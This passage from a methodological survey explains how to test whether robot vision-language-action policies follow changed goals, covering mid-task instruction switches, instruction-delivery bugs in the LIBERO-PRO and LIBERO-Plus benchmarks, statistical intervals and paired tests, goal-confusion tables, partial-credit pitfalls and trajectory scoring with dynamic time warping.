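The tester can also let the robot begin one task and then change the instruction. *DERAIL* (2026) did this with five policies, using pairs of tasks that the policies had mastered. The policies succeeded less often when the switch came later. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the second task in 90.0% of episodes when the switch came at step 10 and in 34.4% when it came at step 25. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 41.1% to 12.2%, and LingBot-VA's from 94.4% to 58.9%. On tasks from CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, π0.5 completed the second task in 0.8% of episodes when the switch came between steps 21 and 27.

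In one example, the robot was reaching for a bowl when the instruction changed to turning on the stove. Sometimes it completed the bowl task anyway, and sometimes it only drifted toward the bowl. The interfering task was sometimes one the robot had not started.

Low success after a switch is ambiguous because the robot has momentum, in a broad sense:

- It may have old actions queued, since many policies plan several steps at a time.
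- It may remember earlier images.
- Its arm is already near the old target, and that view usually precedes a grasp in the training data.
- It may never have practiced moving from there to the new target.
- It may have less time left.

*DERAIL* discarded queued actions and cleared the policy's memory at the switch, which rules out the first two explanations. The third resembles a default goal and the fourth is a form of inability, but the success rate alone does not separate them. Another *DERAIL* experiment, which separates them better, fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction partway through a task. When the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to continue the grasp. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for this, because staying still doesn't require following an unpracticed route.

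Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, offers a way to measure the effect of timing. Each case consists of three runs that are identical until a particular instruction begins. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, a change is present from the start of that instruction. In the third, the same change arrives while the robot is moving. If Y_B, Y_P and Y_M are the three success rates, then

Y_M − Y_B = (Y_P − Y_B) + (Y_M − Y_P).

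The first bracket is the drop in performance from the change itself, and the second is the effect of meeting it mid-motion. The main experiments, which changed the camera view, the objects or the robot but kept the goal the same, show why it is useful to separate the two. Across ten policies, changes to what the robot saw reduced performance by 5.4 percentage points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were there from the start, because the robot had already made progress. For changes to the physical scene or the robot, timing had no detectable effect.

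The same three runs would work for a goal change. Suppose a robot completes the old goal in 95% of runs, the new goal in 90% when it receives it at the start, and the new goal in 35% when it receives it halfway. Changing the goal lowers success by 5 points and delivering it late lowers success by another 55, so the robot can pursue the new goal but has trouble switching to it midway. If the last two figures were 30% and 25%, late delivery would lower success by only 5 points, and the tester should use the ordinary fixed-scene swap to look for a default goal or a missing skill.

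The first bracket now compares success on two different goals, so it includes any difference in their difficulty. A robot that has moved toward the bowl is also closer to finishing the old task but may be farther from finishing the new one. Pakdamansavoji tested the role of progress by resetting the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction while leaving the change in place, and the benefit of a late change disappeared for all ten policies. A tester can use the same reset after a goal change. If the robot then goes to the new target, its position or memory had been preventing it from doing so. If it still goes to the old target, neither can be the reason.

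## Checking goal delivery, feasibility and the number of runs

A goal swap is a valid test only if the new goal reaches the robot. If the tester asks for the cup but the software passes on the old instruction to put the bowl on the plate, a robot that follows instructions will move the bowl, and on video this will look exactly like default-goal collapse. Two public benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, delivered wrong instructions for much of their existence, and correcting them changed some results a lot.

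### An old instruction scored against a new goal

LIBERO-PRO alters LIBERO tasks in several ways, two of which change the instruction. One rewords it and the other names a new goal. Each altered task has a file containing the new instruction and the new success condition. But Chen and colleagues report that the released code took the instruction from the file's name, which still described the old task, so the robot received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal.

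With this fault, a robot that follows instructions perfectly would fail nearly every new goal, just like one that ignores them. The fault also makes robots look better than they are in the rewording test, because every robot receives the original wording.

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports a re-evaluation of π0.5 posted in the benchmark's public issue tracker. Average success on the new goals was 0.04 with the file-name instruction and 0.26 with the correct one, while success on reworded tasks stayed at 0.96. Singh and Kanjilal did not rerun this test, but its results closely match those Chen and colleagues got from corrected code. The table gives π0.5's success rates on the new goals in percent.

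| Suite | Public leaderboard | Re-evaluation, correct instruction | Chen and colleagues, correct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 53 | 53.0 |
| Object | 1 | 10 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 0 | 22 | 21.2 |
| Long | 1 | 18 | 17.0 |

π0.5 still fails about three quarters of the time with the right instruction, so most of the failure is real. But the fault badly distorts comparisons between models. Singh and Kanjilal's own policy averages 0.52 on these goals, which is about fifty times π0.5's leaderboard score and only twice its corrected one. They could not determine which instructions the other leaderboard entries had received.

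*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also reports that a model moved almost identically when its instruction was replaced with a messy one, and cites this as evidence that the model doesn't understand the task. Code that discards the messy text would produce the same movements. It is unclear whether the fault affected that experiment, but comparing movements can't rule it out.

### Stray labels in the instruction

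LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks. In 8,493 of them, the instruction should stay the same while something else changes, such as the lighting or the camera angle. *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that the released code also built these instructions from file names, which added a label for the change to the end of all 8,493. For example, a robot might receive the usual sentence about putting a bowl on a plate, followed by "light 1".

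Clémente and colleagues restored the original instructions and tested a range of policies with and without this change. The table shows some of the policies' success rates in percent.

| Policy | With labels | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 51.5 | 70.8 | +19.3 |
| LeapBot-WA | 71.7 | 79.7 | +8.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8 | 84.9 | +4.1 |
| La-JEPA L | 84.1 | 88.0 | +3.9 |
| π0.5 | 84.3 | 85.7 | +1.4 |
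| NowWAM | 86.2 | 86.2 | 0.0 |

Fast-WAM's original score would have led readers to blame the lighting and cameras for failures that the labels caused. The correction also moved La-JEPA L, Clémente and colleagues' own model, ahead of NowWAM in the ranking.

This fault favors robots that ignore their instructions, because stray words don't affect what they do. But NowWAM may still follow its instructions and tolerate a few extra words.

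The two benchmarks need different fixes. In LIBERO-PRO, the correct instruction is inside the task file. An earlier attempt to fix LIBERO-Plus also used the text inside the files, but only 2,351 of the 8,493 descriptions matched the training instructions exactly. Most of the others were paraphrases, so the robot still received wording changes that the tester hadn't intended.

### Checking the goal, the scorer and the task

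In every episode, the tester should first log the exact goal that enters the network, after all formatting, and compare it with a list of intended goals. Checking every episode is necessary because some software changes only certain inputs. The GR00T implementation, for example, fills in an empty instruction. If the goal is an image, the tester should save it, and if it is a coordinate, the log should include its units and origin.

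Next, the tester should confirm that the scorer uses the same goal. Printing the success condition beside the logged instruction would have exposed the LIBERO-PRO fault in the first episode. It also helps to test the scorer on a few finished scenes arranged by hand. For "put the cup on the plate", it should report success when the cup is on the plate and failure when the bowl is there instead.

The scene can also be wrong, even when the instruction and success condition are correct. Clémente and colleagues found that newer releases of the physics simulator MuJoCo dislodge the bowl from the ramekin at the start of the LIBERO task "pick up the black bowl on the ramekin".

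The last check is to run a *scripted solver*, a simple program that tries to complete the task without a learned policy. Chen and colleagues' solver reads the target's name from the delivered instruction, gets the true object positions from the simulator, and performs a programmed pick-and-place movement. It completed 90 of 100 episodes with new goals in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. If the code had delivered the old instruction, the solver would have fetched the old object and failed. Its success checks the instruction, the scorer and the physical task together.

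The solver's ten failures could come from impossible episodes or from weaknesses in the solver itself. Even if all ten episodes were impossible, they would explain little of π0.5's failure. But a solver that knows every object's position can't show that the object is visible to the robot's cameras or that the robot has learned to grip it. These questions about the robot's ability need separate tests.

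Checking feasibility is especially important when a test moves objects far. LIBERO-PRO includes scenes in which the target is up to 35 cm from its usual place. Singh and Kanjilal judged half of the episodes at that distance impossible. In one direction, the target was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other, the basket was off the table in four tasks, and the file for a fifth would not load. Their policy scored 44.5% with the out-of-reach tasks included and 83.0% without them. π0.5 scored zero either way, so its failure there does not depend on the impossible episodes.

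Running a solver is a safer way to check whether a target is within reach than using a distance cutoff. Singh and Kanjilal classed targets more than 85.5 cm from the robot's base as out of reach. Their percentages imply 89 successes in all 200 episodes but only 83 in the 100 feasible ones, so the policy must have succeeded in six episodes that they had classed as impossible.

For familiar goals, the tester can replay recorded demonstrations instead. Clémente and colleagues replayed all 2,000 demonstrations for the four LIBERO suites from their recorded starting states, and 1,777 succeeded. The other 11% failed even though the same movements had worked before, so a single failed replay is weak evidence that a task is impossible.

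Reproducing a known result is another useful check on the setup. In Singh and Kanjilal's setup, π0.5 scored 100% on unchanged Object tasks and 19.5% when objects changed places, close to the 17% on the leaderboard. This is good evidence that they were running the model properly. However, this check would not reveal the LIBERO-PRO instruction fault, because neither test changes the instruction.

### What zero successes can show

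Suppose all these checks pass, and the robot never puts the cup on the plate in 20 episodes. Its true success rate, the fraction of similar episodes in which it would succeed over the long run, might still be well above zero. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row.

A *Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate p̂ is within z standard errors:

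|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When the robot never succeeds, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, and therefore

p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

Since z² is about 3.84, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%, after zero successes in 20 episodes. After zero in 200, it is 3.84/203.84, or about 1.9%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has no width when p̂ is 0, so 20 failures would wrongly appear to prove that the true rate is 0.

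| Episodes | Interval if none succeed | Interval if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–28% | 24–76% |
| 20 | 0–16% | 30–70% |
| 50 | 0–7% | 37–63% |
| 200 | 0–1.9% | 43–57% |
| 500 | 0–0.8% | 46–54% |

The same calculation works for the rate at which a robot goes to its default goal. In Chen and colleagues' small test with swapped and shifted objects, π0.5 took the wrong object in all nine episodes. That result is consistent with a true rate as low as 9/12.84, or 70%, so it shows that the mistake is common but not that it always happens.

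### Comparing paired runs

The two runs of a goal swap use the same starting state and random seeds so that neither instruction gets easier object positions by luck. Jang and colleagues matched the starting state, fixture placement and the policy's random noise, and ran both episodes of each pair on the same GPU.

The tester must also record the same outcome in both runs, such as whether the gripper went to the cup. "Success" is a worse measure because it would mean moving the cup in one run and moving the bowl in the other.

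*McNemar's exact test* suits such pairs. Jang and colleagues used it to compare how often their new GR00T fine-tune completed a task with and without that task's instruction. Their percentages and paired counts imply the following results for the 200 starting states.

| | Completed without the instruction | Not completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with the instruction | 5 | 179 |
| Not completed with the instruction | 1 | 15 |

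The 20 states where both runs had the same outcome say nothing about which condition is better, so the test sets them aside. If the instruction had no effect, each of the other 180 states would be equally likely to favor either condition, like a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 179 to 1, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 180)/2¹⁸⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵².

The 1 is the number of ways all 180 states could favor one condition, and the 180 is the number of ways exactly one state could go against it. The factor of 2 is included because either condition could be the favored one. Chance is therefore not a credible explanation for the difference.

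Small tests rarely give such a clear answer. If only five states differ, the probability that all five favor the same condition by chance is 2/2⁵, or 6%. With six states, it is 3%, so a tester who uses the common 5% threshold needs at least six states with different outcomes. If the robot behaves the same way in most pairs, finding six may take many episodes.

The tester should also report the difference, because the p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Here the difference is 89 percentage points, from 3.0% to 92.0%.

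Pairing doesn't remove all the randomness. Changing only the policy's noise often changed what the GR00T checkpoints did from the same starting state. Running each state with several noise seeds gives a steadier estimate, but the tester should treat these runs as repeats of one state.

### Episodes that share a task

Wilson intervals and McNemar's test assume that the outcomes of different episodes are independent. For episodes of the same task, they often aren't. If a robot can't interpret the word "ketchup", it will probably fail all 20 episodes that ask for ketchup, wherever the bottle stands.

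A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If each task has m episodes and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n episodes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten tasks, 20 episodes per task and ρ = 0.5, the 200 episodes are worth about 19. If every task is all or nothing, so that ρ = 1, they are worth ten.

Jang and colleagues account for this by resampling tasks. They draw tasks at random from the ten in the test, allowing repeats, and then draw starting states from each chosen task. They calculate the success rate for each of 10,000 such samples and use the middle 95% of these rates as the interval. Fast-WAM, for example, completed some task in 61 of 200 episodes without an instruction. A Wilson interval for that result is 24.5% to 37.2%, while resampling by task gives 21.5% to 40.5%.

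Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it is based on only ten tasks. Resampling also fails when every episode has the same outcome, because every resample then gives the same rate. Jang and colleagues use a Wilson interval in those cases.

Suppose a robot fails all 200 episodes spread over ten held-out goals. The 1.9% limit is reasonable if the claim concerns only those ten goals and each goal had the same number of episodes. If the ten goals are a random sample from a larger set, and the robot either always or never achieves each one, the sample size is ten, and the robot might achieve up to 28% of the larger set. More episodes of the same ten goals would barely reduce that figure, so a tester who wants to generalize should spend the extra episodes on new goals.

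McNemar's test has the same weakness when many pairs share a task. A cautious alternative is to count tasks instead of pairs. If the instruction raises the completion rate in all ten tasks, the probability that all ten would change in the same direction by chance is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.2%.

### Training the robot more than once

All these intervals describe one trained robot. A robot trained by the same method with a different random seed may behave quite differently on new goals.

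Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 three times with the same method and tested each version on 500 episodes of each kind. On unchanged Spatial tasks, the three versions succeeded in 98.2%, 99.0% and 98.0% of episodes. On new goals in the same suite, they succeeded in 21.8%, 28.8% and 15.6%. The Wilson intervals for the best and worst versions are 25–33% and 13–19%, so the gap is unlikely to result from running too few episodes. A developer who tested only the unchanged tasks would have seen almost no difference between the versions.

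The variation can also reverse a conclusion. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T three times to hold still when the input did not specify a task. Depending on the input text, the first version held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, the second in 1.0% to 57.0%, and the third in 25.0% to 81.0%. All three completed over 90% of tasks when properly instructed. Researchers who tested only the first version might have concluded that the method worked, and those who tested only the second would probably have concluded that it failed.

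Three versions are still too few to estimate a method's average score precisely. Chen and colleagues' three new-goal scores average 22.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If scores from repeated training are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the method's average is about 6% to 38%, even though the three scores are based on 1,500 episodes.

A test of one published checkpoint can support a claim about that checkpoint, such as "this version of π0.5 usually takes the familiar object". Supporting a claim about a training method requires testing several robots trained by that method and counting each robot as one observation. A tester who can run 600 episodes will usually learn more about the method from 200 episodes with each of three robots than from 600 with one.

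## Scoring runs by which goal they served

When the instruction is to put the cup on the plate, a robot that misses the cup and one that moves the bowl both score zero. To tell them apart, the tester has to record what the robot reached for and what it achieved in every run, including the failed ones.

### Six scores to record beside success

In the table below, the *named target* is the object in the instruction, and the *default target* is the object of the default goal. At step t, the gripper is at x_t and object o is at p_t(o). The gripper first touches o at step t(o), and the episode ends at step T.

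| Score | Formula | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the named target | 1[t(named) ≤ T] | The arm got to the right object | Whether it only bumped into it |
| Contact with the default target | 1[t(default) ≤ T] | The arm got to the familiar object | Whether it also went to the named one |
| First object touched | argmin_o t(o) | Which object the arm got to first | Whether that object was simply in the way |
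| Committed approach to o | 1[‖x_t − p_t(o)‖ ≤ r for m steps in a row] | The arm went to o and stayed there, even if it never gripped it | Which of two objects it went for, if they are very close together |
| Any completed skill | max_h 1[goal h completed] | The robot can still finish something in this scene | Whether it finished the right thing |
| Final distance | d_T, the distance left to the given goal | How close the result came | Whether the default goal would have ended just as close |

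An arm can touch both objects in one episode, so the two contact scores don't show how often it touched only one. On the Long tasks of LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the named object in 51.6% of episodes and the familiar one in 58.4%, so it could have touched only the named object in anywhere from 0% to 41.6% of episodes. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting separately how many episodes had contact with only the named object, only the familiar one, both, or neither.

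Recording the first object touched gives one answer per episode, but it counts a bump on the way to another object as a choice. A committed approach better indicates where the arm was going, though the tester has to choose r and m. A good threshold falls in a gap in the data. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which tested four policies on putting a green ball in a basket, counted an arm as having started if a joint moved at least 60°. No joint movement fell between 47° and 108°, so any threshold in that range would have given the same counts.

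"Any completed skill" should be measured over the same time window as success. Emukpere and colleagues counted grasps at any point in an episode but successes only at the end. SmolVLA grasped something in 48% of episodes and succeeded in 37%, so the difference could have come from grasping the wrong object or from dropping the right one.

Approach scores are especially useful when an agent rarely finishes anything. In the same study, with each object placed somewhere in its own 12 × 16 cm region, π0.5 succeeded in only 10% of episodes and grasped anything in 11%, but it ended within 5 cm of the named object in 60%. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found a similar gap for a fine-tuned π0 with unfamiliar objects. The model moved toward the right object in 84.5% of episodes and succeeded in 30.4%. An approach score is weak evidence of which goal the agent pursued if the named object is the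 only one within reach.

To calculate a named-goal rate and a default-goal rate, the tester needs a single label for each episode. One workable rule is to use the first goal the agent completed. If the agent completed no goal, the tester uses the first object the agent made a committed approach to. If it made no committed approach, the label is "neither". When both goals involve the same object, the label has to depend on the destination.

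### The goal-confusion table

A *goal-confusion table* shows what the agent did for each goal it received. Its entries are

C(g, h) = (episodes with given goal g in which the agent completed h) / (episodes with given goal g).

Correct completions are on the diagonal, where h = g. If each episode ends at the first completion, adding a column for episodes with no completion makes every row sum to 100%.

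Suppose two robots have practiced putting the bowl on the plate, and the held-out goals are to put a cup, a spoon or a bottle there. All four objects are present in every episode.

| Robot | Instruction names | Cup | Spoon | Bottle | Bowl (default) | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cup | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| A | Spoon | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| A | Bottle | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 85% |
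| B | Cup | 45% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| B | Spoon | 0% | 30% | 0% | 65% | 5% |
| B | Bottle | 0% | 0% | 15% | 80% | 5% |

Both robots succeed in 30% of episodes, with the same success rate for each object. But when robot A fails, it completes nothing, while robot B instead puts the bowl on the plate in 65% of all episodes. B's failures look like default-goal collapse, although the tester still needs separate evidence that B can recognize and handle the other objects. A's failures look more like inability, but A could also be going to the bowl and failing to lift it, so the tester should check which object A approaches.

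Two numbers summarize how heavily the errors fall in one column:

D(h) = the average of C(g, h) over all given goals g ≠ h,

K(h) = Σ_{g≠h} C(g, h) / Σ_g Σ_{k≠g} C(g, k).

D(h) is how often the agent completes h when the instruction names something else. K(h) is the share of all wrong completions that h accounts for. For robot B and the bowl, D is 65% and K is 100%. A hypothetical robot C also completes a wrong goal in 65% of episodes but spreads these errors evenly over the three wrong goals in each row. Its D for the bowl is about 22% and its K is 33%.

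K should be reported with D, because even an agent that makes only one mistake in 500 episodes has a K of 100% for the goal it completed by mistake. The tester should also name the suspected default before looking at the table, because errors can cluster by chance. If an agent makes three errors and each one serves one of three wrong goals at random, at least two will fall in the same column 78% of the time.

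An older measure is precision, the share of all completions that are correct. Robot A's precision is 100% and B's is 30/95, or 32%. Precision can differ widely between agents with similar success rates. Cai and colleagues trained three Minecraft agents of the same design on one task each, and they succeeded in 45%, 46% and 48% of episodes, but their precision was 86%, 55% and 45%. Precision doesn't show which wrong goals were completed, though, so robot C gets the same 32% as robot B. It also leaves out episodes with no completion, so a robot that does nothing in 99 episodes and succeeds in one gets 100%.

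### Completions favor the practiced goal

*When Vision Overrides Language* includes tables of this kind for its physical robot, showing attempts as well as completions. In one scene, the familiar task for π0.5 was to pick up a roll of tape, and the alternatives were to pick up mustard or Pringles. Each cell below shows completions out of attempts, for ten trials per instruction.

| Instruction names | Tape | Mustard | Pringles |
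|---|---|---|---|
| Tape | 10 of 10 | none | none |
| Mustard | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| Pringles | none | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 |

When told to take the mustard, the robot picked up the tape as often as the mustard. But it went for the mustard twice as often as the tape, and it fumbled half of those attempts while never fumbling the tape. An agent is usually most skilled at the goal it has practiced most, so counting only completed runs exaggerates how often it falls back on that goal. It is therefore best to make a second table that counts which goal the agent approached.

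The Pringles row also shows why a low success rate can be misleading. The robot succeeded in only two of ten trials but went for the right object in eight, and it never went for the tape. With ten trials per row, all these rates are rough estimates.

Skill also affects comparisons between agents. *MESA* (2026) made confusion tables for π0.5 and a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. π0.5 was better overall but also completed the wrong task more often, probably because it could finish whatever it started. Its errors fell in a few cells, mostly where it confused similar-looking objects such as peaches and apples, while the diffusion policy's errors were scattered.

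A few cells with many errors are therefore not enough to establish a default goal. If the agent has a default, errors from many rows should appear in that goal's column, including rows for objects that look nothing like it. If only the peach and tomato rows have errors in the apple column, poor recognition is a better explanation.

### Subtracting what a goal-blind agent would earn

Partial credit can reward an agent for pursuing the wrong goal. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures progress as d_0 − d_T, the amount by which the object ends up closer to its destination. Suppose the instruction is to put a bowl on a tray 50 cm from the bowl, and the plate where the robot usually puts the bowl is 10 cm from the tray. A robot that puts the bowl on the plate makes 40 cm of progress, while one that carries it toward the tray but drops it halfway makes only 25 cm.

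The remedy for the undeserved credit is to subtract the goal-blind baseline separately for each goal. If M(g) is the agent's score on goal g and M₀(g) is the goal-blind agent's score from the same starting states, the corrected score is

M(g) − M₀(g),

or, as a share of the possible improvement,

(M(g) − M₀(g)) / (M_max − M₀(g)).

If the goal-blind agent always puts the bowl on the plate, subtracting its score gives the robot that did the same 80 − 80 = 0. This removes the false credit, but the robot that dropped the bowl gets 50 − 80 = −30, even though it was attempting the given goal. Moving the tray to the opposite side of the bowl from the plate works better, because carrying the bowl toward the plate then takes it away from the tray. Comparing whole paths would also help, since the final distance doesn't show how the bowl got there.

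A tester without a goal-blind agent can use the paired runs from a goal swap to measure how much closer the bowl gets to the tray when the instruction names the tray than when it names the plate.

A score based on the named object's movement is less likely to credit the wrong goal than one based on the gripper's distance from that object. If the instruction names the cup and the robot moves the bowl, the cup usually stays where it was, so a score based on the cup's movement shows no progress. A score based on the gripper may still show progress, because if the bowl is 4 cm from the cup, an arm that stops at the bowl may also be within 5 cm of the cup. *Beyond Task Success* adds a useful check by measuring the length of the path each of the other objects travels, which reveals any object that the robot moved and then put back.

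The baseline needs to be specific to each goal because some goals are much easier to achieve by accident. In Minecraft, Cai and colleagues' goal-blind baseline was 44% for chopping trees and 11% for hunting pigs, probably because trees are more common than pigs. An agent that scored 50% on both tasks would be 6 points above the baseline for trees and 39 points above the baseline for pigs. Subtracting the four-task average of 25% instead would give 25 points for both.

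Researchers can also estimate what an agent does when its goal leaves the choice open by giving it a deliberately vague instruction. Xu and colleagues told several policies to move "any can" to a bowl, with four cans on the table. One policy chose the red can in 61% of episodes and the black one in 36%. If that policy took the red can in 65% of episodes when told to, the instruction would have made little difference. Taking one of the other two cans in 30% of episodes when told to would be much better evidence that it used the instruction, because it chose those two in only 3% of episodes combined under the vague instruction.

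### Steps that two goals share

Testers often give credit for completed steps. The household benchmark ALFRED did so in 2020, and the practice continues in robotics. For example, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) gives a robot 0.67 for finishing four of six steps in stacking bowls. This score measures how far a robot gets with a task, but a robot pursuing the default goal could also earn credit if the first few steps are the same.

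In one test from *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0.5 had learned to move a cup to the right and pour Coke into it. When the instruction asked for Fanta or Sprite, it frequently poured the wrong drink, usually Coke. If each step earned equal credit, it would still get half marks for moving the cup, which it would have done anyway. If m of a task's k steps also belong to the default goal, an agent that pursues the default earns m/k of the credit. The tester should count only the steps after the two goals diverge.

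A scorer that checks only the final arrangement can report full success even when the agent fell back on its default. When told to put the banana on the tray before the apple, the same robot often put the apple down first, as it had in training, but both still ended up on the tray.

### Scoring by the first object reached

*Veo-Act* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as following the instruction only if the robot hand comes within a set distance of the named object before it reaches any other. An episode fails if the hand reaches a wrong object first, even if it then goes to the right one. Task success also requires passing this test.

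π0.5 was tested in simulated scenes with and without a distracting object, with the target in the same place. The table shows counts out of 30 episodes.

| Scene | Followed instruction, no distractor | Followed instruction, distractor present | Completed task, distractor present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target outside the wrist camera's view | 30 | 11 | 10 |
| Distractor resembles the target | 29 | 14 | 12 |
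| Distractor on the way to the target | 11 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two scenes, π0.5 nearly always reached the target when there was no distractor, so the distractor caused most of the failures. π0.5 also completed 22 of the 25 tasks in which it reached the right object first, so few failures came after that point.

The third scene is different because π0.5 failed 19 times with no other object to choose. Those episodes count as failures to follow the instruction, but the robot can't have chosen the wrong object. With the distractor in place, an episode would also count as a failure if the hand only came close to the distractor on its way to the right object. The rule would be more informative with three outcomes: right object first, wrong object first, and no object reached.

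Scoring choice and completion separately also shows when an agent chooses correctly but can't finish the task. When objects looked similar, Fast-WAM and π0.5 each reached the right one first in 47% of episodes, but Fast-WAM completed no tasks.

### Scoring how the robot did the task

Some instructions specify the method as well as the result. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboInF*, built eight simulated tasks with six to twelve possible instructions for each starting state. They calculate three scores, each 0 or 1:

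- T, task success, is 1 if the final state meets the goal.
- F, constraint satisfaction, is 1 if the robot meets every condition C_1, …, C_n in the instruction, such as which arm to use.
- J = T ∧ F, joint success, is 1 only if both are.

After training on the benchmark's demonstrations, π0.5 averaged 79.3% on T and 52.4% on J. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by choosing from a fixed set of skills, averaged 28.9% and 17.6%. π0.5's largest gap between T and J came when it had to shake a bottle in a particular way exactly three times. It finished holding the bottle in the requested position in 99.0% of episodes but satisfied the whole instruction in only 1.9%.

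Joint success (J) can reveal when a robot achieves the given goal by pursuing every possible goal. In the task of turning on one of three switches, T requires only that the named switch is on, so a robot that turned on all three would always pass. J also requires the robot to leave the other switches alone and use the correct arm. OpenWAM, a world-action model, scored 88.2% on T and 8.8% on J in this task. Separate results for each condition would show whether OpenWAM disturbed the other switches or used the wrong arm, which these two scores can't.

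J also has a goal-blind baseline. In another task, the robot carries a bottle past a divider with either arm and by one of three routes, which makes six possible instructions. A robot that always used the same arm and route would score up to 100% on T and 16.7% (1/6) on J. π0.5 scored 100% on T and 45.6% on J, so it made some use of the instruction. A tester could find out what it did in the other episodes by checking each run against all six instructions and entering the results in a goal-confusion table.

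### Sorting failures by cause

Xu and colleagues categorized failures for *APT*, a training method they compared with π0.5. They gave each robot a single instruction combining two familiar tasks: put some items in a box and close it, then put another object on a plate. Both robots had succeeded at each task separately more than 80% of the time.

| Outcome in 20 trials | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
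| Success | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong task, or switched tasks at the wrong time | 12 | 2 |
| Right task, wrong object or place | 8 | 4 |
| Physical failure | 0 | 1 |

All 20 of π0.5's failures were related to language, and in 12 of them it chose the wrong task. A success rate of zero alone would not have shown whether the robot was just clumsy. But the label "wrong task" doesn't identify which goal the robot pursued. π0.5 typically continued the first task and tried to put every object in the box. This resembles a default goal, but the instruction did ask for the first task, so the robot may instead have failed to detect when that task was over.

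In a simulated pick-and-place test, Xu and colleagues also scored language following separately from task success. Dividing the success rate by the language-following rate gives an estimate of how often π0.5 finished the task when it had followed the instruction.

| Test | Followed instruction | Succeeded | Success when following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98% | 84% | 86% |
| Unseen objects | 82% | 70% | 85% |
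| Unseen containers | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Unseen objects and surroundings | 62% | 50% | 81% |

Between the first test and the last, the robot's success rate fell by 34 points, but the share of correctly chosen tasks that it finished fell by only about 5 points. Most of the decline therefore came from the robot following the instruction less often. This assumes that every successful run also counted as following the instruction.

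Failure categories are most useful when they separate wrong choices from other problems. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the arm never started in 282 of 1,340 episodes, closed its gripper without the ball in 259, and lost its grip in 161. It picked up a wrong ball in only 18. However, the arm could have gone to a remembered place in some of the 259 episodes, so the tester should also record where the gripper closed.

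The person assigning these labels can introduce bias. In that study, the operator knew which model was running, so the researchers also calculated some measures automatically from the recordings. For a goal swap, hiding the instruction matters more than hiding the model. A rater who doesn't know the instruction can watch the video and write down which goal the robot seemed to pursue, and the tester can then compare that with the goal in the instruction.

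## Reading trajectories for detours toward familiar goals

A robot told to put the cup on the plate may first reach for the bowl, its familiar goal, then turn away and take the cup. If it finishes the task, the final state is the same as after a direct run, so an endpoint score can't show the detour. The path shows when the arm turned toward the bowl and how late it corrected itself. It can also show a hybrid of two learned movements. Chen and colleagues recorded one on LIBERO's Long suite, where π0.5 received a modified instruction about two objects, completed a whole segment of one training task, and then began a segment of another.

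### A detour on a grid

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move one square north, south, east or west. Its familiar goal is four squares north of the start, and the new goal is four squares east. When told to reach the new goal, the agent goes three squares north, four east and three south.

The agent reached the new goal, so it scores a success. But it took 10 moves when 4 would have been enough, so the extra path length is 6. Each step north added two moves, one out and one back. The agent turned back one square short of its familiar goal.

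The tester has to measure where a detour led as well as how long it was, because detours of the same length can have different causes. An agent that first went three squares south would also waste six moves, while heading away from the familiar goal.

### Distance to a reference path

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW), a technique long used in speech processing, measures how far apart two paths are even if the agent moved along them at different speeds. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adapted it for agents that follow navigation instructions. A tester can also use it to find detours.

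1. Record a reference path R for each goal that the scene allows. Demonstrations supply the paths for training goals. For a held-out goal, a scripted solver or a person steering the robot can supply one.
2. Record the agent's path Q in the same form, such as a list of gripper positions.
3. Match the points of Q to the points of R in order. The two starting points must match, as must the two endpoints. Every point needs at least one partner, and the matching can never go backward.
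4. Among all such matchings W, find the one with the smallest total distance:

DTW(R, Q) = min_W Σ_{(i,j)∈W} d(r_i, q_j).

A computer can find this minimum without trying every matching. It fills in a table C, in which each entry is the cheapest way to match the first i points of R with the first j points of Q:

C(i, j) = d(r_i, q_j) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}.

Long paths have larger totals, so Ilharco and colleagues convert the result to a score between 0 and 1, the *normalized* DTW:

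nDTW(R, Q) = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d_th)),

where |R| is the number of points in the reference path and d_th is the distance within which an agent counts as having arrived. A path identical to the reference scores 1.

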